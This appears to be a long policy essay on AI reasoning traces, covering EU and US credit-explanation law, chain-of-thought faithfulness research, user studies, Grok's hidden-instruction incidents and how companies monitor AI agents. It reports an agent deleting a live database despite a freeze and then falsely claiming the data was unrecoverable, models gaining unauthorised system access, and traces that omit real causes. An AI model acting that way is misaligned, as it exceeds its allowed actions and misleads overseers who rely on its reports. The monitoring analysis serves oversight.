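A company can't easily avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that automated credit scoring is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

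The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the decision she was trying to challenge.

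The court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles that it "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not sufficient. For a profile like CK's, the court suggested it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

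A lender that forwarded a raw trace would probably fail this test. The trace is close to the step-by-step description that the court rejected, and pages of restated rules and abandoned approaches aren't concise. A summary is easier to read, but it may not describe what the system applied, and the trace behind it may not either. The judgment doesn't mention language models, so this is an inference from its wording. The wording suggests that a lender can draw on a trace but still has to write an explanation.

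A trace might also contain personal data that the applicant can ask to see under another part of Article 15. The court treated the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet generated about CK as such data. If a lender stores a trace that describes an applicant's income as unstable, the applicant could argue that this description is personal data too. No court seems to have ruled on this.

#### Article 86 and its awkward starting date

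The EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation, which also covers decisions that people make with AI's help. Article 86, as currently published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires a company that bases a significant decision on certain high-risk systems to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry's trade body Leaseurope notes. The article applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so BEUC interprets the GDPR as taking precedence wherever both would apply. In lending, Article 86 will probably matter most when an employee seriously weighs the AI's output against other information. A trace alone couldn't satisfy it, because the trace wouldn't show how the employee used the model's recommendation.

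Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right would apply from that date. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 isn't in those sections, so the amended *Article 113*, which sets the starting dates, doesn't delay it.

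However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The Omnibus also exempts most systems in use before the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027, or for longer if its system's design doesn't change significantly, though the regulation doesn't settle the point.

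The postponement also affects Article 26(11), which requires companies to tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty as subject to a grace period. For now, someone may have a right under the Act to ask what part AI played in a decision, even though the Act does not yet require companies to tell them that AI was used.

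| Step | Main EU rule | What a raw trace can add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that AI was used | GDPR Articles 13 to 15 for fully automated decisions; AI Act Article 26(11) from December 2027 | Nothing, since a person has to know about the AI before asking for its reasoning |
| Learning the main reasons | GDPR Article 15; AI Act Article 86 | Possible reasons, which the company has to check |
| Correcting a wrong fact | GDPR Articles 15 and 16 | The facts as the model understood them |
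| Reaching a human | GDPR Article 22 | A place for the reviewer to start |
| Having evidence preserved | None of these articles requires the company to keep a trace | The evidence itself, if somebody kept it |

### What an American lender has to say

American credit law is narrower but more concrete. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe factors it considered. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, but the lender need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency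 that supplied the report and to tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors.

These duties apply whether or not the lender uses AI. A lender that copied its reasons from a trace without checking them could break the accuracy rule, because a trace may include a reason that played no part in the refusal.

### Is a trace an explanation?

The case for giving applicants the trace usually rests on an argument like this:

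1. The model writes the trace before its answer, and the text feeds into the answer.
2. The trace is in ordinary language, so a person can follow the reasons in it.
3. Those reasons are what led the model to its answer.
4. The trace leaves out nothing that mattered.
5. A correct and intelligible account of what led to a decision is an explanation of it.

If all five claims are true, the trace explains the decision. The claims about timing and language mostly hold for reasoning models. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares these models to people thinking out loud, whose spoken steps feed back into their reasoning, and describes traces as "pre-interpreted" because they already consist of statements in natural language. But this applies only to systems that use the trace to reason. If a lender decides with an ordinary scoring formula and then has a chatbot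 write up the reasons, the write-up plays no part in the decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's stated reasons do not reliably lead to its answer and may omit something important. The November 2026 version says that for an explanation to be faithful, the answer must depend on the written steps, and those steps must include every critical cause. It also asks for sound reasoning, though less strictly, since a model can faithfully report a bad argument.

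In one example from Barez and colleagues' paper, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 centimetres, then uses the correct figure, 13, without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. The paper also describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined remembered patterns for numbers of about that size with a calculation, but when researchers asked for its method, its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues expect such gaps to persist because a model computes many things at once, while a trace is a single sequence of words.

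They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 research papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7 per cent, the method or a safety claim depended on the trace accurately describing the model's reasoning. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine and 3 of the 13 on law and finance. These samples are small, but they come from fields where a person might well need to contest a decision.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply that faithfulness tests based on planted hints wrongly count incomplete traces as false. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed such a test were faithful by other measures. This is a reasonable defence of the traces as a whole, but it wouldn't help an applicant much if the factor missing from their trace were their nationality.

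#### What an imperfect trace is still good for

An applicant doesn't need a complete explanation to contest a decision. If the trace mentions two car loans and the applicant has only one, they can reasonably ask for a new decision without first proving that the error caused the refusal. They can also contest a decision if the trace mentions their nationality, because the lender would have to explain why it was included.

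A trace that never mentions nationality, however, is weak evidence that nationality didn't matter, since models often leave out things that influenced them. A trace can therefore help an applicant challenge a decision much more than it can help a lender defend it.

Barez and colleagues would probably accept most of this. They want people to keep using traces for communication and monitoring, but they object to treating them as sufficient without further checks. They classify a trace that omits a hidden shortcut as "lossy, not false", and still useful if someone validates it. But they call a trace that rationalises a biased answer actively misleading.

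A lender doesn't need the trace to check whether a particular fact mattered. It can correct the fact in the application, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the decision several times, because a model's answers can vary. If the refusals turn into approvals, the fact made the difference. This is close to the information the Court of Justice suggested for CK. But the test can miss a cause when either of two reasons would have been enough for a refusal, because correcting one leaves the other in place.

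### An invented example: the declined loan

Suppose a lender in the EU lets a reasoning model decide on small loans. An applicant asks for €6,000, which he would repay at €190 a month. He takes home €2,400 a month and already pays €310 a month for a car. The lender allows total repayments of up to 30 per cent of take-home pay. His would be €500 a month, or about 21 per cent, so he should get the loan.

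The car loan appears on his bank statement under the dealer's name and in his credit file under the finance company's name, so the model counts it twice. It gets €810, or 33.75 per cent, and refuses.

The raw trace contains the sum, with both €310 payments and the names beside them. If the applicant reads closely, he will see that both payments are for the same loan and can send the contract to prove it. But he has to find the sum among several pages of other material. The model briefly flagged a monthly payment to a leisure company as possible gambling, then discarded the idea. He might spend half his complaint disputing that flag, even though it never counted against him. The trace also contains a remark that many borrowers in his district default, which he has better reason to challenge.

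A summary might state that the model reviewed his income and existing commitments and found the repayments unaffordable. That summary would describe the trace accurately, but it wouldn't let him find the error.

The lender could instead write a statement of reasons and check it against the record. An employee or ordinary software would find each figure in the bank statement or credit file, name the source, and rerun the decision without the doubtful items. The statement might read: "We counted two debts of €310 a month, one from your bank statement and one from your credit file. With only one of them, we would have approved the loan." Both entries are real, so the check wouldn't reveal that the lender had counted the same debt twice, but the applicant would notice at once because he knows he has only one car.

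| What the applicant receives | Can he correct the double count? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal alone | No | He has nothing to contest |
| Raw trace | Yes, if he finds the sum | It includes abandoned suspicions and the lender's 30 per cent rule, and may omit the real cause |
| Summary | Only if it lists the debts separately | It sounds like a full explanation |
| Statement checked against the record | Yes, easily | The lender decides what goes in it |

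The statement also keeps the 30 per cent rule private, because the lender can tell the applicant what would have changed the result without giving the threshold. For an ordinary error of fact, it is better than the raw trace. But the lender has a strong incentive to leave out the remark about the applicant's district, and he would not know to ask about it, so someone other than the lender needs to be able to compare the statement with the trace.

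### Disclosure to a regulator or court

Showing the trace to an authority avoids some of the problems of showing it to the applicant. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that claims secrecy, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the information to the competent authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Similarly, a regulator could read the trace of the declined loan, find the remark about the district and order the lender to disclose only that passage.

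An authority can also look for causes that no single trace contains. In CK's case, a court-appointed expert in Austria wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that CK could verify what the company had told her. A regulator with such a list could check whether similar applicants from different districts got different answers. A difference would be much better evidence of discrimination than anything one applicant could find in his own trace.

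BEUC wants companies to automatically send an explanation with each significant decision, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse a request for an explanation. Automatically sending a short statement of reasons makes sense. It seems enough for the lender to disclose the raw trace on request, with other people's data removed, because most applicants won't want it and those who do will usually have a particular dispute in mind.

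### Traces as evidence

No party seems to have sought a reasoning trace as evidence in any reported case. The nearest case is a dispute over prompts between the Conservation Law Foundation, an American environmental group, and the oil company Shell. According to the law firm Dechert, the foundation's expert witness had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents from Shell's files. Shell asked for the prompts, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the foundation to produce them. This appears to be the first federal decision of its kind about an expert.

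Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, reports that the judge reasoned that an expert's method is open to discovery, and that how this expert narrowed down the documents was part of her method. The two sides had agreed to protect experts' notes, drafts and communications, but the judge did not think the agreement clearly covered prompts. The foundation objected to the order in June. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported a district judge's ruling that the prompts an expert's team uses to choose her documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts in this case.

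GPT-4o doesn't write a reasoning trace before it answers, so there was none to request. If the expert had used a reasoning model, Shell could have argued that the trace was also part of her method, since it might show why the model kept one document and discarded another. A judge might not have agreed, because the expert wrote or approved the prompts but may never have seen the trace.

The foundation also argued that it had no prompts to hand over. HaystackID's *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* explains that a court can't order a party to produce something it doesn't have, and that courts usually accept a party's word on this unless there is solid evidence against it. In this case there was such evidence, because the expert's research assistant had mentioned prompts in a sworn statement.

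#### When the lender never had the trace

Many lenders could truthfully say they don't have the raw trace. A lender that uses a closed model may hold only a summary and an encrypted block, and if it has turned off storage at the provider, the provider may have no copy of the conversation. To read the trace, a regulator would then need the lender to supply the block and the provider to decrypt it. If the lender has deleted the block, the trace may be permanently lost.

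Article 58 of the GDPR at least lets European data protection authorities demand the information they need from both the company responsible for a decision and any company that processes the data on its behalf. The AI Act, as the Omnibus amended it, also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through market surveillance authorities, which may request them from the provider or the deployer. That power covers documents that companies create or keep under the Act, and these may not include reasoning traces.

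A lender that can't see the model's reasoning must still explain its decision. The Court of Justice held that the complexity of an automated decision doesn't relieve a company of this duty, and a lender that chose a model with hidden reasoning can't easily claim ignorance. The lender can still give the applicant the facts it supplied to the model, the rules it told the model to apply and the results of rerunning the decision with a corrected fact. But the rerun is convincing only if it uses the same model and instructions, and the provider may have retired that model by the time the complaint reaches a court.

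## What should a consumer chatbot show?

Unlike the declined borrower, who had a decision to contest, most people who use a consumer chatbot only want to know whether to believe what it tells them, and often they can't check it themselves. The provider also knows little about its users, some of whom have signed up to copy the model or get around its refusals.

The provider's monitors can read every raw trace whether or not users see it, so the reason to display the reasoning has to be that it benefits users or that the public may notice things the provider has missed. Providers disagree on whether to show it. In March 2026, *When the Chain Breaks* listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as showing summaries to chat users, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen as showing the reasoning itself.

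### Does seeing the reasoning help people judge an answer?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The 125 participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the questions themselves. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and the other four each saw something more.

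| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Judgements they got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Their figures for raw traces support only half of this, because people accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. People judged wrong answers best when they saw arguments for and against, but each percentage point for wrong answers represents about one judgement, so the difference could be chance.

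The test was also unusually harsh, since half the answers were wrong. If the same rates held for a chatbot that was right nine times in ten, people would judge 72 answers in 100 correctly when shown the raw trace, 66 when shown arguments for and against, and 59 when shown only the answer. When the AI is usually right, being persuaded by it mostly helps, although the damage may come from the rare wrong answers.

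A study with more than four times as many people found worse results for raw traces. In *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues had 559 people solve ten problems in the style of the American law school admission test. People who saw a summary beside the answer did no better than those who saw only the answer, but they trusted the AI more and found it more pleasant to use. People who saw the full trace of a long-winded open-weight model before the answer did worse than the answer-only group. Every group greatly overestimated its own performance.

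Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people neglect their own knowledge. In Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people acted as hiring managers with advice from an AI. In the second half of the experiment, they could see a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the AI could not see. People who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3 per cent of the time, while those who saw a condensed version, short or long, agreed about 81.5 per cent of the time. The personality rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 15.0 points for those who saw the longer version.

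This is a small effect in an artificial task, but chatbot users are often in the same position. Suppose a tenant in Scotland asks whether a landlord can keep their deposit, and the chatbot assumes they live in England, where the rules are different. Only the tenant could spot the mistake at once, but a fluent account of English law may make them less likely to do so.

#### Which mistakes do people notice?

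In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one piece of AI reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was acceptable. People noticed 69.0 per cent of contradictions and 66.3 per cent of invented details, but only 39.4 per cent of omissions. This is a concern for summaries, which leave things out by design. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Everyone saw reasoning, so the study can't show whether people would have been better off with the answer alone.

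A single sentence about confidence can affect whether people accept an AI's answer. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 68 people in which some explanations ended with a line such as "I feel very certain" and others with an admission of doubt. People accepted 96 per cent of answers with the confident line and 84 per cent of those with the doubtful one. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people pressed a button. However, each group had only about 23 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

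Layout also affects how well people spot errors in reasoning, and their preferences are a poor guide to which layout works best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people examples of reasoning in six formats, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95.5 per cent of the errors and raised false alarms on 7.7 per cent of the sound examples. When the model set out a plan and then carried it out, they located only 57.1 per cent and raised false alarms on 19.2 per cent. Yet slightly more people chose the plan format as their favourite. The examples averaged about four steps, so the result supports short, plain lists but is weak evidence about raw traces that run to thousands of words.

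### What Grok's users discovered

The best argument for visible reasoning in consumer chat comes from two incidents involving xAI's chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users turned on Grok 3's "Think" setting and asked who was the biggest spreader of misinformation. The displayed reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder (TechCrunch, 2025). TechCrunch reproduced this once before Grok went back to naming Trump.

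The instruction was real, although its wording was different. According to eWeek, a user asked Grok to print all its instructions and found one to ignore sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and told users that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Babuschkin added that the company deliberately leaves its system prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of Grok (Latin Times, 2025).

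In July 2025, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* (2025) describes a screenshot in which Grok's reasoning about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians included the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The news agency AFP confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*). Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, also saw Grok search for Musk's posts, but thought there was a good chance that nobody at xAI had intended it.

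xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, was that Grok had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, Grok then searched for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align itself with them. xAI changed the system prompt and published the details.

A provider's monitor could easily have missed both faults. Monitors check for disobedience or deception, but Grok 3 was following an instruction in xAI's prompt and Grok 4 was fitting its answers to its maker's views. Outsiders are more likely to object to such behaviour and have no reason to keep quiet about it.

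### Would a summary have revealed the same?

If xAI had displayed only answers, users might have noticed that Grok 3 avoided two names or that Grok 4 tended to agree with Musk, but they would have had to ask many questions to establish a pattern. Models seldom mention this kind of influence in their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b mentioned misleading hints in 93.0 per cent of its traces and in none of its answers.

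A summary would probably have been enough to reveal that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's posts. Willison could see this from the list of searches, which were actions, so the list would have revealed most of the behavior without any reasoning. The text that users saw in July 2025 may itself have been a summary, since *When the Chain Breaks* classed Grok 4's chat display as a summary eight months later.

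Grok 3 is a harder case. A summary might have repeated the instruction, as Gemini's summaries repeated passwords in Sam and colleagues' experiment. But a provider can tell its summariser to leave out anything from the system prompt, and most providers have good reasons to do so. That rule would hide an embarrassing instruction as well as a legitimate one. Publishing the system prompt is a better safeguard, provided the published version is the one in use. But it would not have exposed Grok 4's behaviour if xAI is right that the model arrived at it without an instruction.

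### When the display misleads or upsets people

Showing reasoning can also lead users to trust the model more than they should. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a bad habit and about a situation that had caused them difficult feelings, such as guilt or stress. Before giving advice, the chatbot showed some of them five seconds of "thinking" that emphasized either empathy or expertise. This text played no part in generating the advice, which came from the same prompt in every group.

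People who saw the empathetic version rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 among those who saw no thinking. The version about expertise raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. One participant said the pause made the conversation feel "more real and human". Others found the display patronising or fake, and some were disappointed because it had led them to expect warmer advice than they got.

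The participants were ordinary adults in an online study, so the experiment doesn't show how such displays affect someone in a crisis. But it suggests that a company could make a chatbot seem wiser and kinder to people who need help without improving its advice. That is a reason for caution about any display that describes the model's good intentions.

Raw traces pose a different risk to vulnerable people, because the model hasn't been trained to word them kindly. If someone tells a chatbot that they feel worthless, the answer may be gentle and sensible while the trace includes reasoning about whether they are suicidal or exaggerating. The provider can't simply train the model to leave out such passages, because its monitors depend on unpolished traces.

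Visible reasoning can also cause more everyday problems. *The Show Your Work UX Trap*, Pan's essay about product design, describes users who argue with a doubt in the trace rather than with the answer, or who see an abandoned idea and conclude that the system is hiding something. Pan gives no data, but some of Sun and colleagues' participants reacted similarly, becoming warier when the reasoning didn't match the answer, even if the answer seemed right.

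### Comparing the designs

All four designs below leave the provider's own monitoring intact, as long as the provider doesn't train the reasoning model on users' reactions to the display. They differ in what they give attackers, the public and someone like the Scottish tenant.

| Design | What an attacker gains | What the public can discover | Recourse for the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only the answers | Patterns across many answers | Can correct the country only if the answer names it |
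| Progress updates | Little beyond the answers | Searches and other actions, as with Grok 4 | Can correct the country before the answer arrives, if an update names it |
| Summary | Some material for training a copy, and occasionally a secret | Hidden instructions, if the summariser keeps them | Can correct the country if the summary states its assumptions |
| Raw trace on request | The exact reasoning, including any dangerous details | Most, though the model may leave out what influenced it | Can correct the country after finding it in a long text |

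Showing nothing is the safest option against copying, and Fernandes and colleagues' results suggest that many users would lose little by it. But reasoning takes time, and *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits made people less likely to keep asking questions. A blank screen can also influence what users expect from the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 43 of the 140 people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and some of them expected a better answer as a result.

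Progress updates give users something to read while they wait, and good ones also let them step in. *PLANTAIN* (2025) describes a method in which the model shows a plan before it starts work. This cut the time to the first response by over 60 per cent and gave users a chance to stop a model that had started from a false premise. The tenant's chatbot could say that it was looking up the deposit rules for England, and if that was the wrong country, the tenant could correct it within seconds. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes a similar tool for agents, which lists the choices an agent has made on its own. The researchers built it because people who watched an agent's trace struggled to pick out its key decisions.

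A summary can hold more, but the evidence from Lim and colleagues favours a few plain steps over an elaborate plan. Palod and colleagues' results give some support for including the best reason to doubt the answer. They also report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found people relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or contradicted itself. A summariser that leaves out contradictions therefore removes a useful warning. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) argues that a summary should link each point to the original text and should not replace conflicting claims with "a single fluent statement". A provider that withholds the raw trace can't offer those links, but it can still include the conflicting claims in the summary.

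Offering the raw trace only on request does not keep attackers out, because they will request it. Ordinary users gain little from the raw trace. Participants in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) wanted to understand the model's reasoning but found its length a serious barrier. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of 18 people, structured diagrams were easier to understand than the raw text. The few users who look for faults and tell everyone else about them would benefit most.

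For a leading closed model with anonymous users, the evidence favours showing progress updates by default and a short summary on request. The updates should name the model's assumptions and searches, and the summary should include sources and doubts. Neither the updates nor the summary should praise the model's care or expertise. The provider should also publish its system prompt. These measures would probably have exposed both of Grok's faults without showing every user the raw trace. A provider that refuses to publish its prompt or show its model's searches has a much weaker case for hiding the reasoning.

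The case for hiding raw traces is weaker if the model is open-weight. DeepSeek, for example, would gain almost no protection from hiding traces in its chat product, and could reasonably show a summary first and offer the raw trace behind a button. A chatbot for people in distress should not offer the raw trace at all. A chatbot that makes decisions about its users should give them a checked statement of reasons as well as a summary.

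This recommendation depends on studies that used different tasks and mostly small samples. Conklin and North are now comparing ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning, and their own workspace. They plan to record how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. If people make both errors least often with raw reasoning, the main reasons to hide it from ordinary users will be the risk from attackers and the harm it might do to some people.

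## What should a company running AI agents see and keep?

A company that runs AI agents usually knows its users, because they are its own staff. Compared with the provider of a public chatbot, it has less reason to fear that strangers will try to copy the model and more reason to fear what the agent does, because the agent has tools and credentials (passwords and access keys) that let it change records, send data or move money. The company is responsible for the damage if the agent deletes the wrong files, but a company that uses a closed model gets at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

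### Where can a monitor sit?

Suppose the bank gives its complaints team an agent that can tidy up customer records. One task might go like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to remove duplicate customers.
2. The model reasons on the provider's servers and decides to delete 4,000 records. Its raw trace mentions that 300 of them have a different date of birth from their supposed duplicates.
3. The provider's server sends the bank a request to run the deletion, along with an encrypted reasoning block and perhaps a summary.
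4. The bank's software runs the deletion with the agent's credentials.
5. The software returns the result, and the model carries on.

The provider can monitor the raw trace from step 2. The bank can monitor the summary, the tool request and the result. It can also hold the request between steps 3 and 4 until somebody approves it.

#### At the provider

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misread its instructions, for example when it is about to transfer sensitive data or make destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation, but it runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each step in advance, so the 4,000 records may already be gone by the time it stops the agent.

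This monitoring can stop the agent only if the bank's software connects through OpenAI's Responses API and uses one of three features that let OpenAI recognise successive requests as one conversation. If the software uses that API without any of these features, the monitoring can only send alerts. It doesn't cover requests through another interface, Chat Completions, although other safety checks still apply there. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it said it had added this monitoring to all tool-using traffic from outside customers. A company that relies on that statement should check which interface its software calls.

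In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the employee who set the task sees the findings and can sometimes let the agent continue, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*. Through the API, the conversation ends permanently and the bank's software receives an error code. The bank's security team gets alerts only if someone has set them up. A workspace owner has to do this for ChatGPT and Codex, and each API project needs its own setup. The alerts include the category of the concern and which request to look up, but not a transcript.

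Letting the employee decide is reasonable for everyday work, especially as OpenAI expects false flags. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports OpenAI's warning that false flags could pause or stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. But the employee may be in a hurry, or may have given the bad instruction. For a mass deletion of customer records, the bank should want a second person to decide.

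Anthropic sends misuse flags to the customer too. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that examine a rolling window of a company's traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials. The customer's staff review the flags, and no Anthropic employee needs to. Judging by those examples, the system is more likely to catch an intruder using the bank's account than an honest agent that deletes the wrong customers' records.

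#### At the operator

The bank's own monitor can use what the bank knows about its data, such as whether a table holds test data or real customers, but the bank has to build it. Niemi explains in a guide for the software company Elastic that Claude Code can export a stream of events that includes each tool's name, whether it succeeded, and whether the call ran automatically or with the user's approval. By default, the stream leaves out prompts and the details of tool calls, so it might show that the agent ran a command but not which one. Anthropic also leaves it to the customer to spot anomalies and raise alerts, so a company that only switches on the export still lacks a monitor.

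If the bank's monitor finds a problem, the bank can halt its own software or revoke the agent's credentials, regardless of what the provider's monitor found.

#### Before the action

If the rule covers the action, an approval step is the only one of these checks that always comes before the damage. OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions even with its monitoring in place. But if the agent asks permission for everything, people will start approving without looking. The bank could let the agent read records and merge a few at a time without asking, but require approval to delete more than 50.

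The approver should see the records themselves as well as the agent's justification. Park and colleagues found that people often fail to notice omissions in an AI's reasoning, so an approver who reads only a summary may not notice that it leaves out the dates of birth.

### How much would each monitor catch?

Suppose the bank's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a month, of which 20 are harmful. A monitor catches 60 per cent of the harmful tasks if it sees only the agents' actions, and 95 per cent if it also reads the traces. Either way, it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless tasks. These figures are invented, but monitors in OpenAI's 2025 experiments also did better when they read the traces as well as the actions.

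The monitor catches 0.60 × 20 = 12 harmful tasks from actions alone and 0.95 × 20 = 19 with traces. It also raises 0.01 × 9,980, or about 100, false alarms.

| What the monitor reads | Detection rate | Harmful tasks caught | Harmful tasks missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions alone | 60% | 12 | 8 | About 100 | 11% |
| Actions and informative traces | 95% | 19 | 1 | About 100 | 16% |
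| Actions and vaguer traces | 75% | 15 | 5 | About 100 | 13% |
| Actions and empty traces | 60% | 12 | 8 | About 100 | 11% |

Reading the traces catches seven more harmful tasks for little extra work. If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the bank's staff spend about 30 hours a month checking alerts instead of 28. But five out of six alerts are still false, so staff will be tempted to dismiss them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would leave about 10 false alarms, and roughly two alerts in three would then be real if the traces are informative.

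If the traces become less informative, the monitor will miss one more harmful task a month for every five percentage points the detection rate falls. The bank would have trouble noticing, because a fall from 95 to 75 per cent would reduce total alerts only from about 119 to 115 a month, which looks like an ordinary quiet month. Detection could fall when a company upgrades its model, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. The only reliable way to measure the change is to plant harmful test tasks and count how many the monitor catches. The bank could compensate by setting the monitor to flag tasks more readily, but if the false-alarm rate rose to 3 per cent, staff would face about 300 false alarms a month.

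The higher figure applies to the provider, which has the raw traces. The figure for a bank that monitors summaries would presumably be between 12 and 19. The advantage of traces is also smaller for harms that take very little reasoning, such as deleting a database.

Catching a harmful task doesn't always prevent the harm either. If half of the alerts arrive after the action, nine or ten of the 19 tasks will already have caused harm, and the bank will need to work out what happened.

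### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, which hosts software projects. The agent deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, after Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. It then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored.

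Lemkin posted screenshots of the conversation on X as it happened, so the public record is unusually good on what the agent did and what Lemkin had told it. The record has much less evidence of why the agent deleted the data. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but it produced that explanation after the event, in response to the question, and it had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. The agent might have lost track of the freeze, misunderstood it, or recognised it and carried on. The trace from just before the deletion could have helped to distinguish these possibilities, though it might have left out the real cause.

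Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to keep test databases separate from live ones. That separation protects customers whatever led the agent to delete the data. The cause matters more when a company is deciding whether to keep using the model for other work, because a model that loses track of an instruction needs different safeguards from one that identifies the instruction and then acts against it.

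A provider is better placed to investigate an incident because it can read its own models' raw traces, while a customer in Lemkin's position has to rely on whatever its logs contain. Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and it planned an independent review with METR.

### What the vendors' logs contain

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell enterprise customers access to detailed records of past activity, which lawyers and security teams search using compliance tools. The most complete records are the transcripts described in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, which cover Claude Code and several other agents. These transcripts never include Claude's thinking blocks, which also hold the readable summaries of its reasoning, so a company can't get those summaries from the transcripts for an investigation.

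| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transcripts of sessions on staff computers | Prompts, answers, tool calls and the text of tool results | All reasoning, including summaries; the system prompt; images | Six years by default |
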